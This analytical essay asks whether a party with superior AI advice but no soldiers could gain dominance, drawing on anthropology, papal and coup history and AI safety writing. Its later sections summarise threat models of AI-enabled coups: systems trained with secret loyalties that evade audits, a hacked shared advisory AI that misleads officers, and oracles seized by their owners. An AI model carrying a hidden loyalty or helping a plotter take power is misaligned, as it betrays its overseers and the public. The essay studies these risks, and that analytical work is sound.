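The anthropologist Christopher Boehm compared accounts of small societies around the world and found that people often actively resisted an overbearing leader. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville course notes on his work list their responses, roughly from mildest to most severe, as cool greetings and ridicule, open disobedience, ostracism, moving away from him, expelling him and killing him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the rank and file dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

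Such equality therefore has force behind it. Boehm described the whole community as a large political coalition that will use force if necessary to protect its members from a bully. A chief who only gives advice has nothing to fear from that coalition, which may protect him like anyone else, but it may turn on him if he starts giving orders. The evidence is probably a little one-sided, though, because anthropologists often heard about these killings from people who had approved of them and had good reason to describe the dead man as a tyrant.

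This is less reassuring for the advised party than it seems. Nearly every man in a band of hunters has weapons and can help stop a bully, but in a modern state soldiers have most of the weapons, so a colonel who oversteps has much less to fear from his neighbours. The party also stops being a mere adviser once it wins office, because governments give orders all the time. It might be safer as a group of experts whom every government consults, but then it would not prevail over its rivals on most important matters.

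### Admired people and frightening people

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, proposed an explanation of why people defer to someone who can't punish them. People learn much of what they know by copying others, so they benefit from staying close to whoever is best at hunting or healing. They offer that person deference and favours in exchange for the chance to watch and learn. Henrich and Gil-White distinguished this prestige from "dominance", which psychologists use to mean getting one's way through force or the threat of it. This report calls that "intimidation" and reserves "dominance" for a lasting position.

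In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues tested whether both methods work in the same group. They divided 191 students at a Canadian university into 36 single-sex groups of strangers. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had twenty minutes to agree on a single ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if it scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her."

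The researchers measured influence partly by asking who had led the task and partly by comparing each student's private ranking with the group's final one. If a student ranked the oxygen tanks first and the group ranked them third, the gap for that item was two. A student with a small total gap over the 15 items counted as influential. The average total was about 38.

The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

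| | Influence as group members saw it | Influence on the final ranking | How much group members liked the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidation | 0.68 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Prestige | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

So students who frightened others and students who were admired seemed equally able to influence the group, though only the admired ones were popular. Both had far less effect on the final ranking than the other students thought. Even the 0.17 is hard to interpret, because a student with sensible private answers could end up close to the group's ranking without saying anything.

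Twenty minutes is also too short to show much about what lasts. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed 263 students in 66 project groups for a 16-week term, with 30% of each student's grade at stake. In the second week, students with more prestige and students who intimidated others both had higher rank in their groups. After that, prestige clearly raised a student's rank over time, while the effect of intimidation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rank also raised prestige, more than prestige raised rank. That would help the advised party, since each victory would make people more willing to follow its advice next time.

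In *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, Cheng (2020) argued that intimidation is unstable because people band together against it, whereas they gain from having skilled people around. But she noted that people also limit what the skilled can take. In many foraging societies, a successful hunter has no right to decide who gets the meat, and his family gets no larger share. People may also turn hostile to someone whose success doesn't benefit them, which gives the advised party another reason to share its gains with its rival.

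Outside the laboratory, intimidation does better than this theory suggests. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, asked 496 people in four rural Colombian communities to name neighbours who had prestige and neighbours who were domineering. Participants also played games in which they could anonymously give money to real neighbours, take it from them, or pay to reduce what a neighbour had. They gave more to prestigious neighbours and punished them less often. They distrusted and feared domineering neighbours and punished them more, but domineering people also had more friends than average and received more gifts. Some people evidently find it useful to stay on good terms with domineering neighbours, perhaps because such neighbours often hold local authority.

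These studies support the idea that influence based on skill lasts longer than influence based on fear. But nobody in the student groups could arrest anyone, so the studies can't show what happens when a person who relies on fear also commands soldiers.

### Why a king stood in the snow

Medieval popes gave orders, even to kings. They enforced them mainly through excommunication, which cut a person off from the sacraments and the company of other Christians. A pope who excommunicated a king might also release the king's subjects from their oaths of loyalty.

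Gregory VII, who became pope in 1073, wanted to stop rulers from appointing bishops. The German king, Henry IV, relied on bishops to run much of his kingdom and kept appointing them. In January 1076 Henry and most of the German bishops told Gregory to step down. The next month Gregory excommunicated Henry, suspended him from ruling and released his subjects from their oaths.

Gregory had no army that could reach Germany. But the Saxon nobles had rebelled against Henry in 1073, and he had not defeated them until 1075. The excommunication gave them and other discontented princes a lawful reason to abandon him. In October the princes announced that they would no longer accept Henry as king if he was still excommunicated a year after the sentence. They also invited Gregory to Germany to judge the dispute.

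Henry crossed the Alps in midwinter to reach the pope first. Gregory feared that the king was bringing an army and took shelter at Canossa, a castle in northern Italy that belonged to Countess Matilda of Tuscany, who had her own soldiers. In January 1077 Henry stood outside as a penitent for three days until Gregory let him back into the Church.

Two months later, some of the princes elected a rival king anyway, Rudolf of Rheinfelden, and a civil war followed. In 1080 Gregory excommunicated Henry again and recognised Rudolf as king. The second excommunication did Henry little harm. More nobles and bishops now took his side, his supporters chose their own pope, Clement III, and Rudolf died of battle wounds that October.

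Henry took Rome in 1084, and Clement crowned him emperor. Gregory held out in a fortress by the Tiber until Robert Guiscard, the Norman ruler of much of southern Italy, rescued him. Guiscard's soldiers sacked the city, which made the Romans so angry that Gregory had to leave with the Normans. He died in Salerno the following year.

Gregory used the same sanction against Henry in 1076 and 1080, with opposite results. The main difference seems to have been how many armed nobles had a reason to act on it. In 1076 many already wanted to be rid of Henry, and they all learned from the sentence at the same moment that they could lawfully break their oaths, much as the vote in Seoul gave every South Korean officer the same reason to stop. By 1080 fewer nobles wanted him gone. Beliefs may also have changed, because Henry had done his penance and Gregory now looked like one side's ally in a civil war.

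### The pope's own enemies

Boniface VIII lost a similar contest in 1303. He had forbidden kings to tax the clergy without his permission, but Philip IV of France stopped gold and silver from leaving the country. This cut off the pope's French income, and Boniface gave way. They quarrelled again after Philip arrested a French bishop in 1301. An assembly of French nobles, clergy and townsmen backed the king, and later in 1302 Boniface declared that nobody could be saved without being subject to the pope.

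In September 1303 Boniface was in Anagni, his home town, preparing to publish Philip's excommunication. The day before he planned to publish it, Guillaume de Nogaret, one of Philip's ministers, broke into the town with an armed band and took Boniface prisoner. Sciarra Colonna, from a powerful Roman family whose lands Boniface had confiscated, joined Nogaret in the attack. The townspeople rose and freed the pope about three days later, but he died within weeks. Clement V, a Frenchman who became pope in 1305, withdrew the measures against Philip and never went to Rome. The popes lived mainly at Avignon from 1309 until the 1370s.

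At Canossa, the armed nobles with a grudge had been the king's subjects, but at Anagni they were the pope's neighbours. Even if Boniface had published the sentence, few powerful people in France would have used it as an excuse to overthrow Philip. In Florence two centuries later, Savonarola's excommunication hurt him because he had many local enemies who could use it.

### Why the papacy outlived its defeats

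Henry and Philip attacked popes, but neither tried to abolish the papacy. Henry needed a pope to crown him emperor, and Philip wanted one who would let him tax the clergy and help him destroy the Knights Templar, a rich military order. Each got a more cooperative pope. The Church also had bishops, land and courts in every Catholic kingdom, and no king controlled all of them. Gregory's supporters elected new popes, who often lived outside Rome until they could return. In 1122, thirty-seven years after Gregory died, Henry's son gave up the right to invest bishops with the ring and staff, the symbols of their spiritual office, though he kept some say over who became a bishop in Germany.

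An institution can therefore lose to force and still get much of what it wanted decades later. It can also survive as another power's tool, as the papacy partly did under Philip. A rival that seized power from the advised party might value the party's skill enough to keep its advisers and replace its leaders.

The popes are an imperfect example of unarmed power, because they governed part of central Italy and hired soldiers to defend it. By the 1860s they depended on French troops to hold Rome. France withdrew those troops in 1870 to fight Prussia, and the Italian army took the city within two months. Since then popes have ruled at most Vatican City, but they still appoint almost all the world's Catholic bishops.

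### Courts without soldiers

In 1788, Alexander Hamilton tried to reassure readers who feared powerful judges under the proposed United States Constitution. He wrote in the 78th *Federalist* essay that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment," and that they would depend on the president's officers even to carry out their rulings.

In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Richard Nixon to give a prosecutor recordings of his conversations about the Watergate burglary. Nixon commanded the armed forces, and the Court had no force of its own to take the tapes from him. His lawyer announced the same day that he would comply. One tape showed that Nixon had tried to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation, and he resigned sixteen days after the ruling. But Congress could remove Nixon from office, which would end his command of the armed forces. A House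 committee was already about to vote on impeachment, and defying the Court would have made his removal almost certain.

President Abraham Lincoln's army defied a judge in May 1861, during the first weeks of the Civil War. Soldiers in Maryland arrested John Merryman, a militia officer they suspected of helping to destroy railway bridges, and locked him in Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the fort's commander to bring Merryman to court and justify the arrest. The commander refused, because Lincoln had authorised the army to hold people without justifying their detention to a court. Taney then sent a marshal to seize the commander for contempt, but the marshal could not get past the fort's gate. Taney excused the marshal from trying again, wrote an opinion that Lincoln had broken the law, and had a copy sent to the president. Lincoln kept his policy, and in 1863 Congress gave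 him the authority that Taney had said he lacked.

Judges can avoid such defeats by not giving orders that others are likely to ignore. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that President Thomas Jefferson's government was wrongly withholding William Marbury's commission as a justice of the peace. But he ruled that the Court could not order the government to deliver it, because the law that allowed such an order was unconstitutional. Like Clastres's chiefs, the Court gained influence by not giving a command. Jefferson had nothing to disobey, and the Court had claimed the power to strike down laws.

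People who lose in the Supreme Court can also hope to win a later case, but the advised party's rival cannot.

### A country without an army

Costa Rica is an example of how a government without an army can respond when a neighbour attacks. In 1948 its Congress annulled a presidential election that the opposition had apparently won. José Figueres, a farmer and businessman, raised a rebel force and defeated the government in about six weeks of civil war. On 1 December, as head of the temporary government, he abolished the army. The 1949 constitution bans a permanent army but lets the country raise troops for its defence, and Costa Rica kept armed police.

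The first invasion came ten days after the announcement. Exiles loyal to Rafael Ángel Calderón Guardia, a former president on the losing side of the war, crossed the border from Nicaragua with the help of its dictator, Anastasio Somoza. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States (OAS), founded that year, under a mutual defence treaty that had come into force the week before. The OAS sent investigators and criticised Nicaragua for not stopping the exiles. It also told Costa Rica to stop harbouring armed groups that wanted to overthrow Somoza. The invasion failed, and the two governments signed a friendship pact in February 1949.

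Abolishing the army did not immediately end the danger of a coup. That April, Figueres's minister of public security, Edgar Cardona, seized barracks in the capital but soon gave up.

In January 1955, when Figueres was the elected president, exiles invaded from Nicaragua again, this time with aircraft that fired on Costa Rican towns. The OAS sent observers within days and asked its members to help Costa Rica get planes, and the United States sold it four fighters for a dollar each. Volunteers and police fought the invaders on the ground, and the remaining exiles retreated into Nicaragua.

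Costa Rica relied mainly on a protector, which chose whom to help. Seven months earlier, exiles whom the CIA had armed and trained had invaded Guatemala. Its elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, appealed to the United Nations, but the United States helped keep the matter off the Security Council's agenda, and he resigned before OAS investigators could arrive. Guatemala had an army, but its officers would not fight for him. Having an army therefore did not guarantee safety, and neither did the OAS when its strongest member wanted the government gone.

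Costa Rica has also used courts that have no soldiers. After Nicaragua sent troops into a disputed border wetland in 2010, Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice. The court ruled in 2015 that the land was Costa Rican, and Nicaragua later paid about $380,000 in compensation.

Costa Rica has not had a successful coup since 1948, and power has passed peacefully between parties many times. Having no army probably helped, though the country had held competitive elections for decades before the 1948 civil war and its army was already small. But Costa Rica is safe rather than dominant, since it does not get its way with its neighbours on most matters.

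The advised party would be much safer in a country like this, where its rival would have no officers to call on. But it would first have to persuade an army to disband. Figueres didn't need the army's agreement because he had just defeated it.

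## Can good advice be turned into command of force?

Unlike Figueres, the advised party starts with no force of its own, but its advisers could help it get some. It could win office and take over the state's police and army, rebuild those forces to make them less likely to rebel, find an ally who has soldiers, or develop better weapons than its rival has. At present, all four routes require many people to cooperate, which also gives the rival a chance to notice.

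### Inheriting the state's forces

Adolf Hitler gained control of every armed force in Germany eighteen months after he was appointed chancellor. He had first tried to take power by force, in Munich in November 1923, but the police fired on his marchers and the putsch collapsed. After that he sought office through elections and bargaining. The Nazis won 33% of the vote in November 1932, less than in July but more than any other party. On 30 January 1933 President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, largely because Franz von Papen and other conservatives urged him to. Only three members of the new cabinet were Nazis, and Papen, the vice-chancellor, expected to control them.

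The Nazis first took control of the police. Hermann Göring, one of the three, took charge of Prussia's interior ministry, which controlled the police that Papen had taken from the Social Democrats six months earlier. In February he replaced police chiefs, promised to protect officers who shot the government's enemies, and enrolled about 50,000 auxiliaries, most of them from the Nazis' paramilitary forces. After an arsonist burned the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. In March the Nazis used the same decree to take over the police in other German states.

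Hitler still needed other parties' votes to pass the law that would let his cabinet legislate without parliament. It required a two-thirds majority, and his party had won 44% of the vote in the election of 5 March. The Catholic Centre Party supported the law after he promised to respect the Church's rights. The law passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. Nazi paramilitaries were in the building during the vote, and the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding.

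Hitler took longer to gain command of the army, which had about 100,000 soldiers and looked to Hindenburg as its commander. He promised the generals rearmament, but they feared the SA, the largest Nazi paramilitary force. It had grown to about three million men, and its leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to absorb the army. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, the SS, a smaller Nazi force, killed Röhm and dozens of others with weapons and transport from the army. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the president's powers, and soldiers swore an oath to him by name.

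Good advice could have helped with much of this, especially in deciding whom to bargain with and in what order. But Hitler also needed Hindenburg's signature, the Centre Party's votes and the generals' consent, and each of them thought they were getting something in return. He also already had the SA, with about 400,000 men, when he became chancellor. So the case shows how an office-holder can take control of the state's forces one at a time, but not that a party without a militia could do it.

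Hitler's rivals saw at once what he was doing, because nearly all of it happened in public. They struggled to stop him because most of the steps had a legal form and because, by the end of February, four weeks after he became chancellor, the police were already arresting people who might have organised resistance. A party with good advice could expect to gain control of the police fairly quickly if it got the interior ministry, but a party can govern without getting it, as Aung San Suu Kyi's did in Myanmar for five years.

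### Building a second force

Once in office, the party could create another armed force to protect it from the army. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, who studies it, told Hamilton College in 2020 that the new force might be a presidential guard, a militia or militarised police. It reports to the government outside the army's chain of command, and it can reach the buildings that coup plotters would need to capture.

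De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had forces such as a presidential guard, mainly because some soldiers then had a reason to fight back. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains, members of a presidential guard expect a new regime to demote or disband them. They therefore have less reason to join the plotters than the officers Naunihal Singh interviewed in Ghana, who wanted to join whichever side was winning.

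However, rulers with rival forces did not face fewer coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Officers may resent losing money and status to the new force. To use invented figures, suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the government has a 2% chance of falling each year. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30% but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year, the government's risk rises to 2.4% that year, then falls to 1.2% if the chance of an attempt returns to 4%.

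De Bruin's result also casts some doubt on the idea that plotters wait until their chances are good enough. If they did, rival forces should reduce the number of attempts without changing the success rate. Perhaps plotters misjudge how hard the guards will fight, or are angry enough to accept worse odds.

The type of force may matter. De Bruin's later book compares four rulers who created new forces in the 1960s. Those of Cuba and Sierra Leone built up militarised police and survived. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard and Modibo Keïta of Mali a popular militia, and their armies overthrew both. De Bruin also collected data for the book on 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). In that data, new militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new guards and militarised police had no clear effect, so Ghana does not fit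 the general pattern.

These figures could mislead a party looking for advice. De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. She also studied countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Even defeating the plotters may cause great harm, because a coup is more likely to become a civil war when a second armed force resists it. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another attempt in 1965 led to civil war.

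The new force can also turn on the government. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026), in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, point out that the presidential guard led the 2023 coup in Niger. They describe the guard as one of the country's most professional and best-equipped units, which made it useful both to the president and to anyone who wanted to remove him.

Advice could help the party choose what type of force to create and when, but it could not hide the recruits, barracks and budget from the army. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht found that plotters in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 tended to strike either just after a change of power or after a ruler had stayed far too long. A party that created a force just after taking office would therefore be provoking the army when it was already at high risk of a coup.

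### Borrowing someone else's soldiers

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives three counterexamples to the claim, made by some people who discuss AI takeover, that a conqueror would need more power than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515. Kokotajlo attributed these victories to better technology and strategy, and argued that neither advantage had to be enormous.

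Historians put more weight on allies and disease. At the siege of Tenochtitlán, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs. The siege could almost as accurately be called an Indigenous war against the Aztecs with Spanish help. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox killed thousands in the city and badly weakened its army. Pizarro arrived just as a civil war between two Inca brothers was ending.

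Disease does not explain the Portuguese victories, because the people of the Indian Ocean ports had lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. But Afonso captured trading ports, not empires, and he had ships with heavy guns. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read more history and had not changed his overall opinion. The cases show that conquerors can start with far fewer soldiers than the society they attack, but it is unclear how much of the success came from strategy, since all three men also had steel weapons and soldiers who knew how to use them.

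The objection about allies makes Mexico a better case for the advised party. Cortés acquired most of his army by learning which groups hated the Aztecs and bargaining with those groups. He depended on Malintzin, an enslaved Indigenous woman who interpreted for him and explained local politics. But the Tlaxcalans fought him before they joined him, and they might never have listened to an adviser who arrived without soldiers.

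An actor that borrows an army still has to deal with its owner afterwards. Cortés did well out of this and, as Macmillan notes, asserted Spanish authority over the peoples who had helped him. Papen, who had helped Hitler into office but had no force of his own, did badly. During the killings of 1934, the SS shot two of his aides while he was under guard at home. The advised party's position is much closer to Papen's.

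A foreign protector may be safer because it is less likely to want to rule in the party's place. In December 2025, soldiers from Benin's special forces seized the television station and tried to detain the president. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes report that loyal troops ended the attempt within hours, helped by Nigerian air strikes and a rapid intervention by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. ECOWAS had threatened to use force against the Niger coup two years earlier but never did. Very good advice might help a government secure a promise of protection, but the protector still decides whether to keep that promise.

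A treaty with a protector works best if rivals know about it, because it may deter them. But if a rival hears of private talks with officers at home, it can accuse the party of planning a coup and present its own coup as a defence of the constitution.

### Inventing better weapons

If its advisers were as good at science as at politics, the party might try to make up for its lack of soldiers with better weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Progress would be fastest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments. Weapons research needs both. A computer may produce a promising missile design in an afternoon, but engineers still have to build and test the missile.

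The party would also need factories and people to operate the weapons. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that building a significant military force today takes many people a long time, so a government would notice a private army and shut it down. Secrecy would be extremely hard but not impossible. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and most did not know what they were making. But that was a wartime government project, and Soviet spies still learned of it.

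The advised party would have no such cover in opposition. In office, it could use the state's laboratories, but it would normally hand the finished weapons to the army, where the rival's friends might receive them first.

### When soldiers are machines

All four routes require somebody to agree to carry out the orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this requirement. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, officials and workers, and power is spread through society because any of them may refuse. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a single person could seize a country and keep it without anyone's willing help. Strikes would also lose much of their effect, because machines could replace the strikers.

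The argument assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that robots can fully replace soldiers. Forethought identifies three ways such systems would make coups more likely.

1. Singular loyalty: AI systems openly obey one leader. For instance, a president might insist during a crisis that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and nobody might settle what they should do if his orders are illegal.
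2. Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve an institution but really serve someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. Each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, until some of them were controlling weapons.
3. Exclusive access: a few people have far better AI than everyone else and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research.

A plotter would need to control only part of the army. Davidson suggested in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a tenth of the army's machines might be enough if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This resembles older coups in which a few battalions succeeded because the others stayed in barracks, except that no human officer would have to be persuaded to stay there.

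The advised party's position is closest to exclusive access. When asked whether a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, Davidson called it "a lot less clear" than with loyal machines. He thought the most obvious use of superior advice would be to find ways to get loyal machines into the army and other important institutions. Without them, a plotter might need secret automated factories to produce new weapons, which assumes much more about what AI can do.

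### How much human help would remain?

One objection is that somebody has to maintain the machines. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) summarises an argument he made with the security researcher Bruce Schneier in *Foreign Affairs*. They think a dictator who replaces officials with AI will come to depend on a few engineers, whose work he can't evaluate. The engineers could delay a warning or let a recognition system fail on the day a challenger marches on the capital. Gunitsky and Schneier compare them to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect emperors but sometimes chose new ones.

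Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. Gunitsky gives the example of a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from using the AI company Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ruler whose police depended on such a system would run the same risks as one who relies on a foreign protector, including the loss of that support.

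This objection is strong as long as AI needs human engineers. It would fail if AI could maintain itself, and Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI would soon be able to. But even then, the first people to automate an army would have needed engineers, who could have refused or warned others.

Another objection is that armies change slowly. Steckler (2026), a former company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of American helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, he says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet. Most military equipment needs people to operate it and has no connection to the internet. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks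 until 2019. Steckler is arguing against scenarios in which AI rebels against everyone, but a human plotter would face the same equipment.

Forethought responds to such arguments by saying that war, or the threat of it, could force armies to automate quickly, and that partial automation might be enough. Steckler is probably right about the United States in the next few years, but a small state that relies on a few thousand guards would have far fewer people to replace, and its ruler may be more eager to replace them.

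Davidson told AXRP that a new test might expose an AI's secret loyalty years later, so a company might not know until quite late whether it could get away with planting one. He expected that AI far smarter than people would eventually find a way to do so. The company would also have to get the loyalty into hundreds of different military systems while the armed forces were checking for foreign sabotage. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that a company able to train an AI to hide its aims should worry that the AI is hiding some from the company too. Davidson answered that good internal tests might reassure the company, but agreed that such fears could make it hesitate.

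Machines could also be harder to misuse than soldiers if their designers trained them to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends this, along with buying military AI from several suppliers and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it for a coup. But designers would have to decide what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, and generals may not want weapons that can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow the kind of disobedience that people are capable of. It suggests that countries might even insist that their enemies keep humans in control, because they would fear a fully automated enemy more.

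### What has changed since 2025

In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought AI deception was still basic and easy to discover. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that by 2026 researchers could train secret loyalties into openly available models without audits of the models' outputs detecting them. It also reports that one widely used model had systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. These findings make the second risk factor more credible, although a loyalty is much easier to hide from an auditor who sees only a model's answers than from one who can inspect its training.

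In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimated in November about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people would end up in control of humanity's future. The estimate assumes that AI far smarter than humans arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Most of the risk involves heads of government, such as an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI, or an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and stop it. These numbers combine personal guesses with a simple model, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. The ranking suggests that leaders whose office already gives them command of some force are better placed to gain more than company leaders are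 to acquire it.

### Where advice alone would be enough

Some of these dangers arise only if AI controls weapons, factories or computer networks, but others can arise if AI just answers questions and people act on the answers.

| Danger | Could an AI that only gives advice provide it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Winning elections and taking over the police | Largely | Voters, coalition partners and obedient officers |
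| Choosing a force to balance the army | Yes, the plan | Recruits, money and time |
| Misleading officers about who is winning | Yes, if they all trust the same AI | Control of its answers and some soldiers |
| Designing new weapons | Yes, the design | Tests, factories and operators |
| Replacing soldiers or strikers | No | Robots and AI workers |
| Taking over an automated army | No | AI that controls the weapons, or people who can hack it |

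In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice, and a few plotters hack it to send them all a message that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters in Singh's cases needed a radio station to spread that message, and officers knew that whoever held the station might be lying. Officers might be less suspicious of an AI whose other advice had been right for years.

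An actor with excellent advice but no soldiers might turn other people's soldiers against one another, or keep them in barracks for a day. Keeping control afterwards would be harder, because people would learn that the advice was false, and the officers would still have their weapons.

Forethought recommends sharing AI's strategic abilities widely, including with every political party, so that no one group gains such an advantage. That would protect a country from an actor with AI advice that wanted to seize power. It would do less for a party with AI advice that only wanted to keep winning elections, because its rival would then have equally good advice as well as allies in the army.

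## Does restricting an AI to answering questions limit its owner's power?

Building AI systems that only answer questions might also make superior AI advice less dangerous. This restriction might stop an AI from doing harm of its own accord, or stop its owner from doing harm with it, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Similarly, a safe-breaker in prison can't rob a bank himself, but if he is allowed telephone calls, he can tell someone else how to do it.

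### What the proposals say about owners

The definition of an oracle AI used earlier comes from *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They were mainly worried about what a very intelligent system might do by itself, so they looked at ways to confine one, such as cutting its connections to the outside world and limiting what it can say. They thought an oracle might be safer than an AI that acts freely, but still dangerous, partly because it might persuade its operators to give it more freedom. They wrote much less about how to control the operators.

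In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom did not think that limiting an AI to answering questions was enough to limit its owner's power. He thought such an AI, which he called an oracle, could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. The operator might have no right to that power and might use it selfishly. Bostrom suggested paying close attention to who asks which questions and who sees the answers. He also considered building an oracle that refuses to answer if it predicts that the answer would lead to a catastrophe.

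In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a narrow task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Nobody would need to build a single AI with long-term goals of its own. Drexler accepted that bad actors could use such services, but he thought a decisive advantage would require abilities far beyond everyone else's, not just far beyond human abilities. Someone advised by such a service would lose that advantage once a rival bought the same service.

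The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how certain each answer is. They suggested using it as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking a proposed action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a set limit. The same check could screen an owner's questions, but an owner who sets the limit can also raise it. Someone could also turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer, much as people use human advisers.

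### Why an owner might still be weak

An owner whose AI only gives advice needs people to carry it out, and any of them may refuse. Suppose a plan needs all ten people involved to agree. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the plan has only about a 35% chance of going ahead.

Even people who are willing to help may not follow the same plan. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models this problem in a company where each manager makes one decision. The company earns more if each decision suits the market, and still more if the decisions fit together, as when a luxury brand makes its goods in small batches. A strategist can announce a plan to coordinate the managers. But Eric van den Steen, whose work Gans builds on, found that a strategist who doesn't control the main decisions has a credibility problem. Each manager doubts that the others will follow the plan, and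 so has less reason to follow it.

A simplified example shows what this would mean for the advised party. Two ministers each decide whether to follow the adviser's plan. A minister gains 4 if his choice turns out to be right and 6 if it fits his colleague's. He thinks his own idea has a 70% chance of being right and the adviser's a 20% chance. If p is the probability that his colleague follows the plan, then following it is worth:

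0.2 × 4 + 6p = 0.8 + 6p

If he goes his own way, his choice won't fit his colleague's, and he can expect 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. So he follows the plan only if he thinks there is at least a one in three chance that his colleague will. A prime minister could order both to follow the plan, but an adviser can't commit either of them to anything.

Authority matters less once people trust the adviser. If the minister thinks the adviser's idea is as likely to be right as his own, following the plan is worth 2.8 + 6p, and he has no reason to refuse, whatever his colleague does. Gans similarly found that strategists need less formal control as they become more credible. He assumed that AI would be most credible where data is plentiful and least credible where decisions require judgement. Elections produce a lot of data, but coups are rare in any one country. Ministers might therefore trust the advice for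 years and start to doubt it when a coup begins.

A rival could also take the AI away. The computers that run it are in a building that a few dozen police officers could occupy. Human advisers might refuse to work for the people who arrested their employer, but an oracle that answers anyone who asks would work just as well for the officers as for the party. The owner could protect it with passwords, but the officers could also arrest the people who know them. An oracle may therefore be more tempting to seize than a team of advisers.

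### What willing people could do with the answers

These limits are weaker if the owner already has people who will follow orders. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, laboratories and members who were willing to kill. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo but harmed nobody, apparently because it had used a vaccine strain. Two years later its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. A purer batch would probably have killed many more.

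Better technical answers could have made both attacks much deadlier. But they would not have made the group dominant, because the police raided its buildings within days of the second attack and soon arrested its leader. A small group that knows how to make a weapon can do terrible damage and still have no way to govern afterwards.

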